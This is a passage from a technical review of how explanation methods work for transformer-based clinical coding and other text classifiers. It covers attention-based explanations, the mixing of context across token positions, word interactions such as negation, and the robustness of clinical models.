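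In clinical coding, a position highlighted by the convolutional network of Mullenbach and colleagues can hold information from only a ten-word window, while one highlighted by the transformer of Huang and colleagues can hold information from a whole segment. Highlighting is therefore likely to be a poorer guide to which words decided the code in the newer system, although neither of the 2019 experiments tested this.

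In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and adjusted them freely for each text. Nobody had shown that a working model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

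Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the tasks, including both clinical ones. They first made the model give every position the same attention weight. F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for diabetes and from 0.94 to 0.90 for anaemia, the two largest drops of the six. It hardly changed on two news tasks, and they concluded that attention cannot explain predictions that do not depend on it. Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between runs, so two equally good versions of a classifier could highlight different words in the same note.

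The third test used a simple model that processes each word in isolation, trained with fixed weights for the words. If the LSTM's attention had found useful words, its weights should help this model even without context. In the fourth test, a new LSTM, the adversary, was trained to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The simple model then received the adversary's weights as well.

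| Source of the word weights | F1 of the simple model, diabetes | F1 of the simple model, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Attention of the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Attention of the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original attention weights clearly carried information about useful words. The adversary's results are harder to interpret. For anaemia, the simple model did just as well with the adversary's weights as with the original ones, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the many positive cases and to a smaller difference between the two sets of weights. For diabetes, it did badly with the adversary's weights, but this adversary was also a worse classifier, with an F1 of 0.69. A milder diabetes adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775, although its attention weights still differed a good deal from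 the original ones (the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.41, where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 means no overlap). Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report how well the simple model would do with this milder adversary's weights.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mostly about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention, and that this is a concern for anyone who wants the one faithful account of a decision. They defend attention as a plausible account that contains real information. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful scores for input words, since gradients, LRP and occlusion exist for that purpose.

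### Why many attention patterns give the same output

None of these three experiments used a transformer. Their results apply most directly to a label-wise attention layer on top of one, because that layer, like the models in the experiments, has a single set of weights over contextual embeddings. Inside the transformer there is no single set to examine. The smaller BERT has 144 heads, which together compute about 38 million attention weights for a text of 512 tokens. The steps that add back the old vectors and apply the feed-forward networks have no attention weights.

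Brunner and colleagues proved that even a single head's weights are ambiguous in a long text. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Consider one head and the position i that it is updating. The head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼtⱼ to that position, where tⱼ is the value vector at position j after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Each value vector in the smaller BERT has 64 numbers, so the vectors tⱼ span at most 64 dimensions. Now change each weight by an amount δⱼ. The output stays exactly the same if

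Σⱼ δⱼtⱼ = 0

This condition amounts to at most 64 linear equations. A text of 512 tokens has 512 unknowns, so at least 512 − 64 = 448 independent changes satisfy it. The new weights must still sum to 1, which adds the equation Σⱼ δⱼ = 0 and leaves at least 447. The weights must also stay positive, and they do if the change is small enough, because softmax never returns exactly zero. Infinitely many attention patterns therefore give the same output, and every later layer receives the same vectors from all of them.

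Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted average of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, even though the middle token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second.

The ambiguity grows with the length of the note. If a model with heads of the same size took in 2,000 tokens at once, at least 1,935 independent changes to a head's attention weights would leave its output unchanged. Label-wise attention allows even more freedom, because the logit for one code depends on the weights only through the single number β·v. For a summary of 1,485 tokens, at least 1,483 independent changes to the weights preserve the logit. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar observation about binary classifiers to explain why Jain and Wallace's alternative weights should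 not be surprising.

The proof shows that some of the variation in the attention weights has no effect on the prediction, and that a reader cannot tell which part by looking at the weights. It does not show that the model could have produced the other patterns, because the queries and keys fix one set of weights for a given note.

Brunner and colleagues split a pattern of weights into a component that changes the output and a perpendicular one that does not. They propose subtracting the second and call what remains effective attention. In the three-token example, effective attention is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for both patterns. The third token now ranks first because its value is the largest. Effective weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative.

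In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical on Wikipedia passages shorter than 64 tokens, as the theory requires. On longer passages, up to 128 tokens, their correlation fell as length increased. Raw attention in the middle layers has a large peak on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a text segment. This peak disappears in effective attention, so it had no effect on the output. But effective attention still describes only one head at a time, and it scores positions rather than words.

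### Repairs with fixed rules

Several methods start from attention weights and add information that the weights lack. The simplest multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so token j gets the score ‖aᵢⱼtⱼ‖. A separator with a large weight and a short vector then gets a small score. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a partial remedy because it ignores the rest of the network. The method also doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the three-token example, the scores are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 for the first pattern and 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 for the second, so the top-scoring word changes although the output does not. Lengths also have no sign, so vectors that cancel each other out can all get high scores.

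Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to combine attention weights across layers. If the classification token has a weight of 0.5 on the position of "pneumonia" in the second layer, and that position had a weight of 0.45 on "No" in the first, this path gives "No" a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers adds up the weights of all such paths. Before multiplying, rollout averages each matrix with one that puts all of each position's weight on itself, to account roughly for the step that adds the position's old vector back.

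Rollout does not use the value vectors or the feed-forward networks, and its scores are never negative. It also does not use the label, so if a classifier predicts many codes from the classification token's final vector, rollout gives every code the same scores. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, compared rollout's highlights with words that people had marked as grounds for the sentiment of film reviews, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness. Rollout had an F1 of 0.13, against 0.33 for the raw weights of the last layer and 0.26 for marking words at random.

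GlobEnc combines the two ideas by applying rollout to scores based on vector lengths. DecompX uses the vectors themselves instead of their lengths. It writes each contextual embedding as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and carries this sum through every component of the network. If the attention weights are held fixed, averaging the vectors preserves the sum exactly. The feed-forward networks are harder to decompose because they apply a non-linear function. Suppose "pneumonia" contributes 3 to a unit, "no" contributes −4, and the unit turns any negative total into 0. The arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide that 0 between the two words, so the method needs a rule, as LRP does. Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves out each word's effect on those weights.

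Raiyan and colleagues used both methods to shorten prompts. They scored the tokens with a BERT model, kept the top half and gave those to Llama 3 8B. On a classification task, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.92 with GlobEnc and to 0.87 with DecompX. On a reasoning task, DecompX did better: accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.27, compared with 0.15 for GlobEnc. The experiment measures how well Llama performs with the remaining tokens, so neither result shows which method describes BERT better.

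Gradients can make attention-based scores specific to a label. A 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, averages over the heads and combines the layers much as rollout does. A large weight therefore contributes nothing if the output is insensitive to it. However, the method discards negative products, so the map omits most evidence against a diagnosis. For ICD coding, Edin and colleagues' AttInGrad method combines attention with gradient times input.

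A single gradient has the levelling-off problem described by Sundararajan and colleagues. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, therefore applied integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the word embeddings. For a head with attention matrix A_h, in a layer whose matrices together are A, the scores are

Attr_h = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its own integral. The path starts with all the layer's attention weights at zero and scales them up together. By completeness, the layer's scores add up to the output with attention minus the output without it. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps, which took about a second for 128 tokens.

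The scores were tested by removing heads from BERT models trained on four language tasks. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer reduced accuracy steeply, while choosing heads by their average attention had less effect. This is good evidence that the scores find important heads, but it does not test the ranking of individual words. Each score belongs to a pair of positions in one layer, so someone must still choose how to combine thousands of these scores into one per word. Along the path used to compute the scores, the attention weights also sum to less than 1, which never happens when the model runs normally.

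### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over heads, as Chen and colleagues did, assumes that all heads are equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace the average with a weighted sum:

scoreᵢ = Σ θ_lh · A_lh(i)

A_lh(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to token i, averaged over the tokens of the generated text. The coefficient θ_lh sets how much the score relies on that head. The coefficients were learned by blocking attention to random halves of the input and recording how the probability of the generated text changed. This was done 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, for a total of 64,000 forward passes. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

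In tests on summaries, question answering and chains of reasoning, the method predicted the effect of removing text about as well as fitting a separate LIME-like formula to each example. Plain averaging did badly on one model, Phi-3.5-mini. The coefficients also worked on kinds of text not used in training. The method has stronger support than any attention map alone, because its coefficients come from interventions on the model. But it predicts the effect of removing several tokens by adding their scores, so it leaves out interactions between them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on generated text, and a classifier for thousands of ICD codes might need different coefficients for different codes.

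Mihaila's method, ExpNet, uses the attention weights between each token and the classification token, in both directions, from all twelve heads of BERT's last layer. A small network turns these 24 weights into a score for the token. Mihaila trained the network to reproduce which words had been marked as the grounds for a label, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly. Human annotators marked the words in one dataset, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them in the other two.

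ExpNet matched human markings better than all the older methods on sentiment, grammar and hate speech, even though it was never trained on the task being tested. On the grammar task its F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.36 for the best older method and 0.39 for marking words at random. Mihaila considers agreement with people a sounder standard for high-stakes uses than tests that remove words. For a clinical classifier, that standard is risky because ExpNet is trained to produce highlights that look right to people, even when the classifier relied on something else.

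## Does the score at a position belong to the word written there?

An attention weight is assigned to a position in the note, but by the last layer the vector at that position also holds information from other words. Classifiers that pool without attention have the same problem. The problem is easiest to see in the simplest such classifier, which freezes a pretrained encoder, averages its final vectors and trains a linear layer on the average.

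### An exact split over positions

This classifier's logit is the offset b plus the sum of n position scores, w·hᵢ/n, where w is the trained weights and hᵢ is the final vector at position i. Computing these scores requires no baseline or approximation, which makes them an attractive way to colour the words of the note.

Take the text "no pneumonia", and suppose that the encoder does nothing except mix the two words. Before mixing, the product with w is −2 for the vector of "no" and +1 for the vector of "pneumonia". After mixing, the vector at "no" is 0.4 "no" and 0.6 "pneumonia", and the vector at "pneumonia" is 0.3 "no" and 0.7 "pneumonia". Leaving out b, the logit breaks down as follows:

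| | From the word "no" | From the word "pneumonia" | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of "no" | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Position of "pneumonia" | −0.30 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Word contribution | −0.70 | +0.65 | −0.05 |

Each row adds up to the score of one position, and each column adds up to the contribution of one word. The scores and the contributions both total −0.05. But a map of the position scores would colour both words faintly, even though each word has a strong effect and the two effects nearly cancel.

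Position scores can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a second encoder puts 0.2 "no" and 0.8 "pneumonia" at the position of "no", and 0.5 of each at the position of "pneumonia". The logit is still −0.05, and the words still contribute −0.70 and +0.65. But the position scores are +0.20 for "no" and −0.25 for "pneumonia", so the map would show the negation as evidence for the disease.

The word contributions in this example depend on fixed mixing proportions, but a transformer's attention computes the proportions from the words that are present. Deleting "no" leaves "pneumonia" with nothing to mix with and raises the logit to +1, so the occlusion score of "no" is −1.05 rather than −0.70. Deleting "pneumonia" leaves a logit of −2, so its occlusion score is +1.95 rather than +0.65.

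*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, a method that preserves the original proportions. It replaces only a token's value vector with zeros and leaves the query and key alone, so the layer's attention weights do not change. The distance each of the layer's output vectors then moves measures how much that position drew on the token. The word contributions in the table likewise count what each word supplied under the original proportions.

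### How much of a word stays at its own position

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT with a method that they call Hidden Token Attribution. It uses gradients, but of a vector inside the network instead of the logit. For the vector hⱼ at position j after some layer, the share of input token i is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The numerator measures how much hⱼ changes when the input embedding xᵢ changes slightly. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the shares add up to 1. The method needs no label, so it could be applied to the smaller pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. The texts were 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase collection, with 21,723 tokens in all.

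A token contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. An equal share would be much smaller, at 1.7% in a text of average length (58 tokens). In the first three layers, the token at a position was always the largest contributor to the vector there, but in the last two layers, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

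The nearest neighbours contributed most to the mixing in every layer examined, although the contribution of distant words grew in the later layers. A misplaced score will therefore often be close to the word it belongs to. The classification token is an exception, because it collects information from far away.

These percentages depend on the measure. A gradient shows how sensitive one vector is to another, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that it ignores the size of the input's actual effect. The paper tested several measures on 2,138 sentences in which one word determines the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" determines which is correct. Value Zeroing identified the determining word better than the other measures across the layers, while raw attention did worse than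 random scores. Gradient-based scores found the word only in the early layers.

The paper also compared each measure, combined over all layers, with the effect of blanking out each word. In the fine-tuned model, the rank correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.16 for gradient times input and −0.07 for attention. Even Value Zeroing was a weak guide to the effect of blanking out a word. The comparison used gradients of the prediction, so it does not directly test Hidden Token Attribution.

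A third measure, taken one layer at a time, seems to conflict with the finding of heavy mixing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) counted everything in the attention step, including the old vector that each layer adds back, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They split the output at each position into a part from that position and a part from all the others, and compared the lengths of the two parts. Judged by attention weights alone, 97% of the output in BERT would come from other positions. Their measure put the share at 19% per layer on average, and at 16% in RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

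A small amount of mixing in each layer can add up, so a low figure per layer does not mean that the final vector consists mostly of its own word. If each of twelve layers kept 81% of the original and the shares simply multiplied, about 8% would remain, which is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found. The match is only rough, since Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward networks and the two measures already disagree after one layer. They disagree partly because Hidden Token Attribution adds up the effects of the other tokens one by one, while Kobayashi and colleagues first add the other tokens' vectors, which can cancel. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* adds that from the second layer on, the old vector that a layer preserves is itself a mixture.

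### Why a mixed vector can still identify its word

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether the word at a position can still be identified from its final-layer vector. They trained a linear map from these vectors back to input embeddings, applied it to held-out sentences, and picked the token in the same sentence whose embedding was closest to the result. This identified the right token at 93% of positions, compared with about 2% for guessing.

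This result is compatible with an own share of 10.7%, because identifying a word requires only that the vector retain some information about it. Suppose the final vector at "pneumonia" has two numbers. The first records which word is at that position, and the second records whether the text denies a disease. A linear map can identify the word from the first number every time. But if the classifier's weights are w = (0, −3), the position score depends entirely on the second number, which came from "no". A real vector has 768 numbers, so it can hold both kinds of information.

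Brunner and colleagues also see no necessary conflict between the two findings, though they call for more work on how mixing and identifiability are related. They could recover neighbouring words from a vector too, but much less often than the word at the position itself. The 93% is good evidence that researchers can match final vectors to words, but it is not evidence of which part of a vector a classifier uses.

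Later studies found a similar loss of token identity with depth. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) reports that tokens became gradually harder to recover from the first to the last layer of RoBERTa-large. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, followed single words through a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the closest vocabulary entry was still "ashamed" after nine layers. After the twelfth, the closest entries were the separator token, "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". They did not train a map to recover the word, so it may still have been recoverable, but the closest entry no longer identified it. They attribute the change in the last layers to fine-tuning.

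In decoders, a single vector can hold a good deal of the preceding text. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a system to reconstruct passages from Llama-3.1-8B's vector at the last token. Word overlap with the original (ROUGE-1, where 1 is complete) was about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens and 0.36 for passages of 64. The reconstructions preserved the general topic better than the wording.

In *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026) used a BERT model that labels each token as part of a biomarker or not. In "Patient is treated for ER positive breast carcinoma", where "ER" means oestrogen receptor, the model labelled "ER" as part of a biomarker with certainty, but it also gave "positive" a probability of about 5%, and "breast" and "carcinoma" small fractions of a percent. In "admitted to ER", where "ER" means emergency room, the model wrongly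 labelled "ER" as a biomarker and gave every other word a probability of zero. Jiwani and colleagues attribute the difference to related words influencing each other's vectors. That is plausible, but the two sentences share few words, and "positive" might receive some probability even without "ER" beside it.

### Ten trainings of one coding model

Edin and colleagues studied what this means for a working ICD classifier. Its encoder is a version of RoBERTa pretrained on biomedical articles and clinical notes. On top of that they put a modified form of the label-wise attention used by Huang and colleagues, because the original sometimes crashed during training. Each code j has a learned vector cⱼ, and the model computes keys K and values V from the final vectors of the note:

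Aⱼ = softmax(cⱼKᵀ)

probability of code j = sigmoid(layernorm(AⱼV) · w_out)

Here layernorm is a standard rescaling step and w_out is a learned weight vector. The weights Aⱼ are the attention explanation for code j.

Edin and colleagues trained this model ten times on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights among other things. They compared the explanations with the marked evidence in 61 test notes from MDACE. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports 586 evidence spans in these notes. For each method, they chose the cut-off that worked best on 60 other notes and highlighted every token that scored above it. F1 here measures how well the highlighted tokens match the marked ones. An explanation is empty if no token in the note reaches the cut-off.

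They noticed that attention and gradient times input often failed on different examples, and so they multiplied the two. The resulting method, AttInGrad, gives token i the following score for code j:

scoreᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ · ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ‖₂

The second factor is the L2 norm of gradient times input. The attention weight Aⱼᵢ applies to the final vector at position i, while the norm is computed for the word that entered the network there. The score is therefore high only if the classifier gives weight to the position and its output is sensitive to the word. For example, a comma with an attention weight of 0.30 and a norm of 0.1 gets an AttInGrad score of 0.03. The word "pneumonia", with an attention weight of 0.10 and a norm of 0.9, gets 0.09 and ranks higher.

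| Relevance score | F1 in %, mean and standard deviation over ten seeds | Empty explanations in % |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1 |
| Attention times its own gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 64.7 |

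AttInGrad had the best F1 and left far fewer codes without any highlighted evidence than attention did. It also did better than attention in faithfulness tests that mask tokens. The slow methods were run on only one trained model, where AttInGrad's F1 was 39.9, against 36.1 for LIME, 32.9 for occlusion and 21.5 for KernelSHAP. Attention rollout did hardly better than random scores.

The explanations also matched the marked evidence less closely when the model missed a code it should have predicted. AttInGrad's F1 was 43.9 for correctly predicted codes and 35.7 for missed codes. For attention, the figures were 39.6 and 27.7.

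The ten models, trained with different seeds, were almost equally good at coding (mean micro-F1 67.7, standard deviation 0.3), but the quality of their attention explanations varied widely. Edin and colleagues describe the variance of attention and AttInGrad as three times that of the gradient-based methods. In the table, the standard deviation is 4.4 times as large for attention as for gradient × input, and 2.7 times as large for AttInGrad. But integrated gradients varied as much as AttInGrad, so using gradients does not guarantee stable explanations. When Edin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 242 test notes, the spread was smaller for all these four scores, but attention still varied over three times as much as gradient × input.

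Beckh, Heuser and Rüping later compared the highlighted tokens themselves in *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025), using models that Edin and colleagues had released. They applied AttInGrad to two groups of ten models, where the models in a group differed only in their seed. On average, two models both highlighted only 52 to 57% of the tokens that at least one of them highlighted. A hospital that retrained its coding model could therefore get the same codes with noticeably different highlights.

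On 17 cases with more complete annotation, a single model trained without evidence spans found 60% of the marked tokens on average. All ten together found 87%, but precision fell from 70% to 49%. Beckh and colleagues conclude that equally accurate models pick up different valid evidence. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the models rely on the same words but hold the information at different positions.

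### Does the encoder store context in punctuation?

Edin and colleagues found that many of the tokens with the most attention contained no letter or digit. Such tokens, mainly punctuation and line breaks, made up 32.2% of the test notes but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Trained models with more of them among their five top-scoring tokens tended to give explanations that matched the evidence less well. Over the ten seeds, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.71 for the two scores that use attention, and −0.50 for gradient times input.

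Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5 to 40.2 and that of AttInGrad from 41.5 to 42.4, but made almost no difference to gradient times input. Punctuation therefore accounts for over half of the gap between attention and AttInGrad.

To explain this, Edin and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder may store information about the context at positions where the token itself has little meaning, and that the final attention layer then collects it. Training does not reward the model for keeping information about a word at that word's position, so the storage position can differ from one seed to the next, and the attention map can differ with it. The two encoders in the "no pneumonia" example differ in this way, since the words contribute the same amounts in both but at different positions.

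A large attention weight on punctuation may also have no effect on the logit. Brunner and colleagues found a sharp peak of raw attention on punctuation in the last layers of BERT, and it disappeared in effective attention, like the peak on the separator. Erasing the final vector at a comma in the coding model and checking whether the code's probability falls could distinguish the two explanations, but Edin and colleagues did not do this. Their faithfulness tests mask the comma in the input, which is not enough because the encoder could store the same information at the position of the mask.

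Edin and colleagues' results for a model trained on marked evidence give some indirect support to the storage hypothesis. This training, which pushes the final attention weights towards the evidence spans, raised the F1 of attention from 36.6 to 42.2 but the F1 of gradient times input only from 31.6 to 32.0. If the model had learned to rely on better words, both should have improved clearly. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected a mismatch between positions and words. They also came close to the 42.2 without marked evidence, reaching 41.9 by using AttInGrad on a model trained to predict codes with most tokens masked.

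Other encoders behave in ways that fit the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues found that by the last layer of BERT, the vectors for nouns, verbs and adjectives retained more of the original word than those for determiners, prepositions and symbols. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) altered vectors inside models such as RoBERTa while they resolved an ambiguous pronoun. The results suggest that information from the decisive context word is combined at other positions in the sentence before it reaches the pronoun. Neither study tested whether a classifier uses context stored in the vectors of punctuation marks.

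Most of the direct work on punctuation concerns decoders. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained models to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns, in model families including OPT, Phi and Llama. Removing punctuation from the input also lowered accuracy, for example from 0.388 to 0.359 for Llama 3 8B on a test with long texts. The reconstruction results show that the vectors at punctuation tokens contain information about the preceding text. The removal test is less clear, because a text without punctuation is also harder to understand.

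In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer simple logic questions and then set vectors to zero at chosen positions. In GPT-2, the vectors at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of twelve layers. The same was true in one of 24 layers in DeepSeek and in none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result should be interpreted cautiously because the prompts end with a question mark, and a decoder has to gather its information at the last position whatever token is there.

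Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from a different text, then asked a question about that other text. When they made the swap at the fourth layer, DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the new vector about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The swap had little effect on Gemma. So some transformers store information in punctuation, but not all do, and the coding model of Edin and colleagues still needs to be tested separately.

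Looking at short passages instead of single tokens reduces the problem, since most mixing is local. *CoLa-ICD* (2026), a coding system that still uses label-wise attention to select evidence, tested windows of five tokens. Removing the window with the most attention for a code lowered that code's probability more than removing a random window did. A random window is a weak baseline, because in a long discharge summary it rarely has anything to do with the code. But the result indicates that the region matters to the prediction, even when the highest weight within it falls on a comma.

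## How does the effect of a word depend on the words around it?

Words interact when the effect of one word on the logit depends on other words in the note. Interaction is separate from mixing, which determines where a transformer holds information about a word. In the earlier example with fixed mixing proportions, the final vectors were thoroughly mixed, but each word still contributed a fixed amount to the logit. Researchers can study interaction without looking at any vectors, by running the classifier on different combinations of words.

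### The part that belongs to two words at once

In the toy classifier, adding "no" to "pneumonia" lowers the logit from 3 to −1. The interaction term is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones:

I(no, pneumonia) = f(both) − f(no) − f(pneumonia) + f(empty) = −1 − 0 − 3 + 0 = −4

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, use the general form of this sum. If v(T) is the output when only the items in T are present, the term for a set S is

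I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

Shapley values split the −4 equally between the two words, which produces the +1 for "pneumonia" and the −2 for "no". Occlusion assigns the full −4 to each word, so it counts the interaction twice. In a group of k interacting words, each word receives 1/k of the interaction term under Shapley values and all of it under occlusion.

A reader cannot infer the interaction from the scores. A different classifier, in which "pneumonia" always adds 1 to the logit and "no" always subtracts 2, would have the same Shapley values for this text, but it would give "pneumonia" alone a logit of 1 instead of 3.

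Liao and colleagues tested how much the effects of single findings leave unexplained when language models choose a diagnosis. They took 500 structured cases, selected eight findings in each, and ran five open models on every combination of the eight. They measured the log-probability of a diagnosis minus that of its closest competitor. Among the top-ranked terms, single findings accounted for 18.0% of the total strength, single findings and pairs together accounted for 45.6%, and terms for three findings made up the rest.

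These percentages probably overstate how much the larger groups matter. Each three-way term combines eight outputs, so small irregularities add up, and the output can switch between competing diagnoses. The items were also whole findings, not tokens. But even allowing generously for these problems, a list of eight separate scores would have described these models poorly.

### Where clinical notes produce interactions

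*Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) distinguishes six ways a note can mention a condition: as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional, or belonging to someone other than the patient. The same word for the disease appears in all six. Other kinds of context matter too, as these invented examples show.

| Context | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No fever, cough or pneumonia" | One "no" reverses three findings |
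| Uncertainty | "Chest film to rule out pneumonia" | The disease is only a suspicion |
| Family history | "Mother died of pneumonia" | The disease belongs to another person |
| Past and present | "Pneumonia in 2009, resolved" | The disease may not justify a code for this stay |
| Section heading | "Discharge diagnoses: pneumonia" | The deciding words may stand many lines earlier |
| Multi-word term | "Heart failure", "kidney failure" | "Failure" supports a different code in each |
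| Repeated mention | "Admitted with pneumonia … treated for pneumonia" | The second mention adds little |

Negation alone takes many forms. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) includes the phrase "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg", where "no" applies to the pain but not the abrasion. In "no further investigation of weight loss", it applies only to the investigation, so the patient has lost weight. Dutch clinicians also write a minus sign after a term to negate it. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives examples of negation without a negating word, such as "NAD" (no abnormality detected) and "normal chest x-ray scan".

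Repeated mentions cause a different problem. Let a and b mark two mentions of pneumonia, either of which is enough for a logit of 3:

f(a, b) = 3a + 3b − 3ab

If a note mentions a disease twice, and the classifier's logit is 3 with either or both mentions and 0 with neither, occlusion gives each mention a score of 0, because removing one leaves the logit at 3. A map of occlusion scores would therefore leave the decisive word uncoloured wherever it appeared. Shapley values give each mention 1.5, but with ten mentions they would give each 0.3, so a disease that the note mentions often could look less relevant than one it mentions once.

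Copying makes this common. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) cites a study of nearly 3 million outpatient notes in which median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) found that redundancy in MIMIC varied greatly by note type, from 0.12% for one kind of nursing report to as much as 97 to 98% for residents' admission notes. Much of the redundant text repeats other notes, so the difficulty is greatest for classifiers that take several of a patient's notes at once.

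### How clinical models respond to changed context

Transformers can learn to detect negation well when researchers train them for it. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* reports an F1 between 0.91 and 0.96 for RobBERT, a Dutch transformer, depending on the type of record. A rule-based system scored between 0.73 and 0.93. Annotators had marked 1,748 of the study's 12,419 medical terms as negated.

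A classifier that isn't trained specifically to detect negation may not learn to distinguish present findings from negated ones. The BERT model in *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* counted both findings in "no chest pain or dyspnea" as adverse events. Another BERT model, in *Extracting Family History Information From Electronic Health Records*, extracted schizophrenia from a sentence stating that there was no known history of it. These examples come from error analyses, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

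The evidence is more favourable for outcome prediction, where *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) reports that negation did not generally mislead the model. The model did make some errors, such as taking "abstinent from alcohol" as a sign of alcohol dependence syndrome. That error has some basis, since doctors are more likely to record abstinence in patients who once drank heavily.

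In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) altered test sentences in sixteen ways and corrected the expected answers where a change affected the meaning. One word-level change per example lowered the scores of two clinical transformers by 5 to 9 points on average, depending on the task. This average combines negation with synonyms, abbreviations and missing words, so it does not show the effect of negation alone. In one example, the first sentence reports mild aortic stenosis, and the altered second sentence denies any narrowing of the aorta. ClinicalBERT had classified the original pair correctly, but it classified the altered pair as neutral instead of contradictory.

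Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a version of MedGemma correctly answered 82.4% of a set of chest X-ray questions, but only 43.1% of those with explicit negation. The model works with images as well as text, so the result applies only indirectly to classifiers of clinical notes.

Patient details are another kind of context. van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, changed only the age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and ran three BERT models on every version. The models shared an architecture and fine-tuning data and had similar accuracy (AUROC between 82.6 and 84.3% for mortality), but they responded differently to the changes. CORe's predicted mortality rose and fell across ages in line with the training data, while BioBERT's hardly changed until the age reached the marker for patients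 over 90.

Mentioning any of four ethnicities slightly lowered predicted mortality in all three models. In PubMedBERT, it fell from 0.333 to between 0.329 and 0.331. Describing the patient as transgender lowered it to 0.326, compared with 0.335 for female and 0.333 for male patients. The training data contained only seven transgender cases. The models also predicted a higher risk of cardiac dysrhythmias at age 73 than at 74, which van Aken and colleagues attribute to the models not recognising these as consecutive ages.

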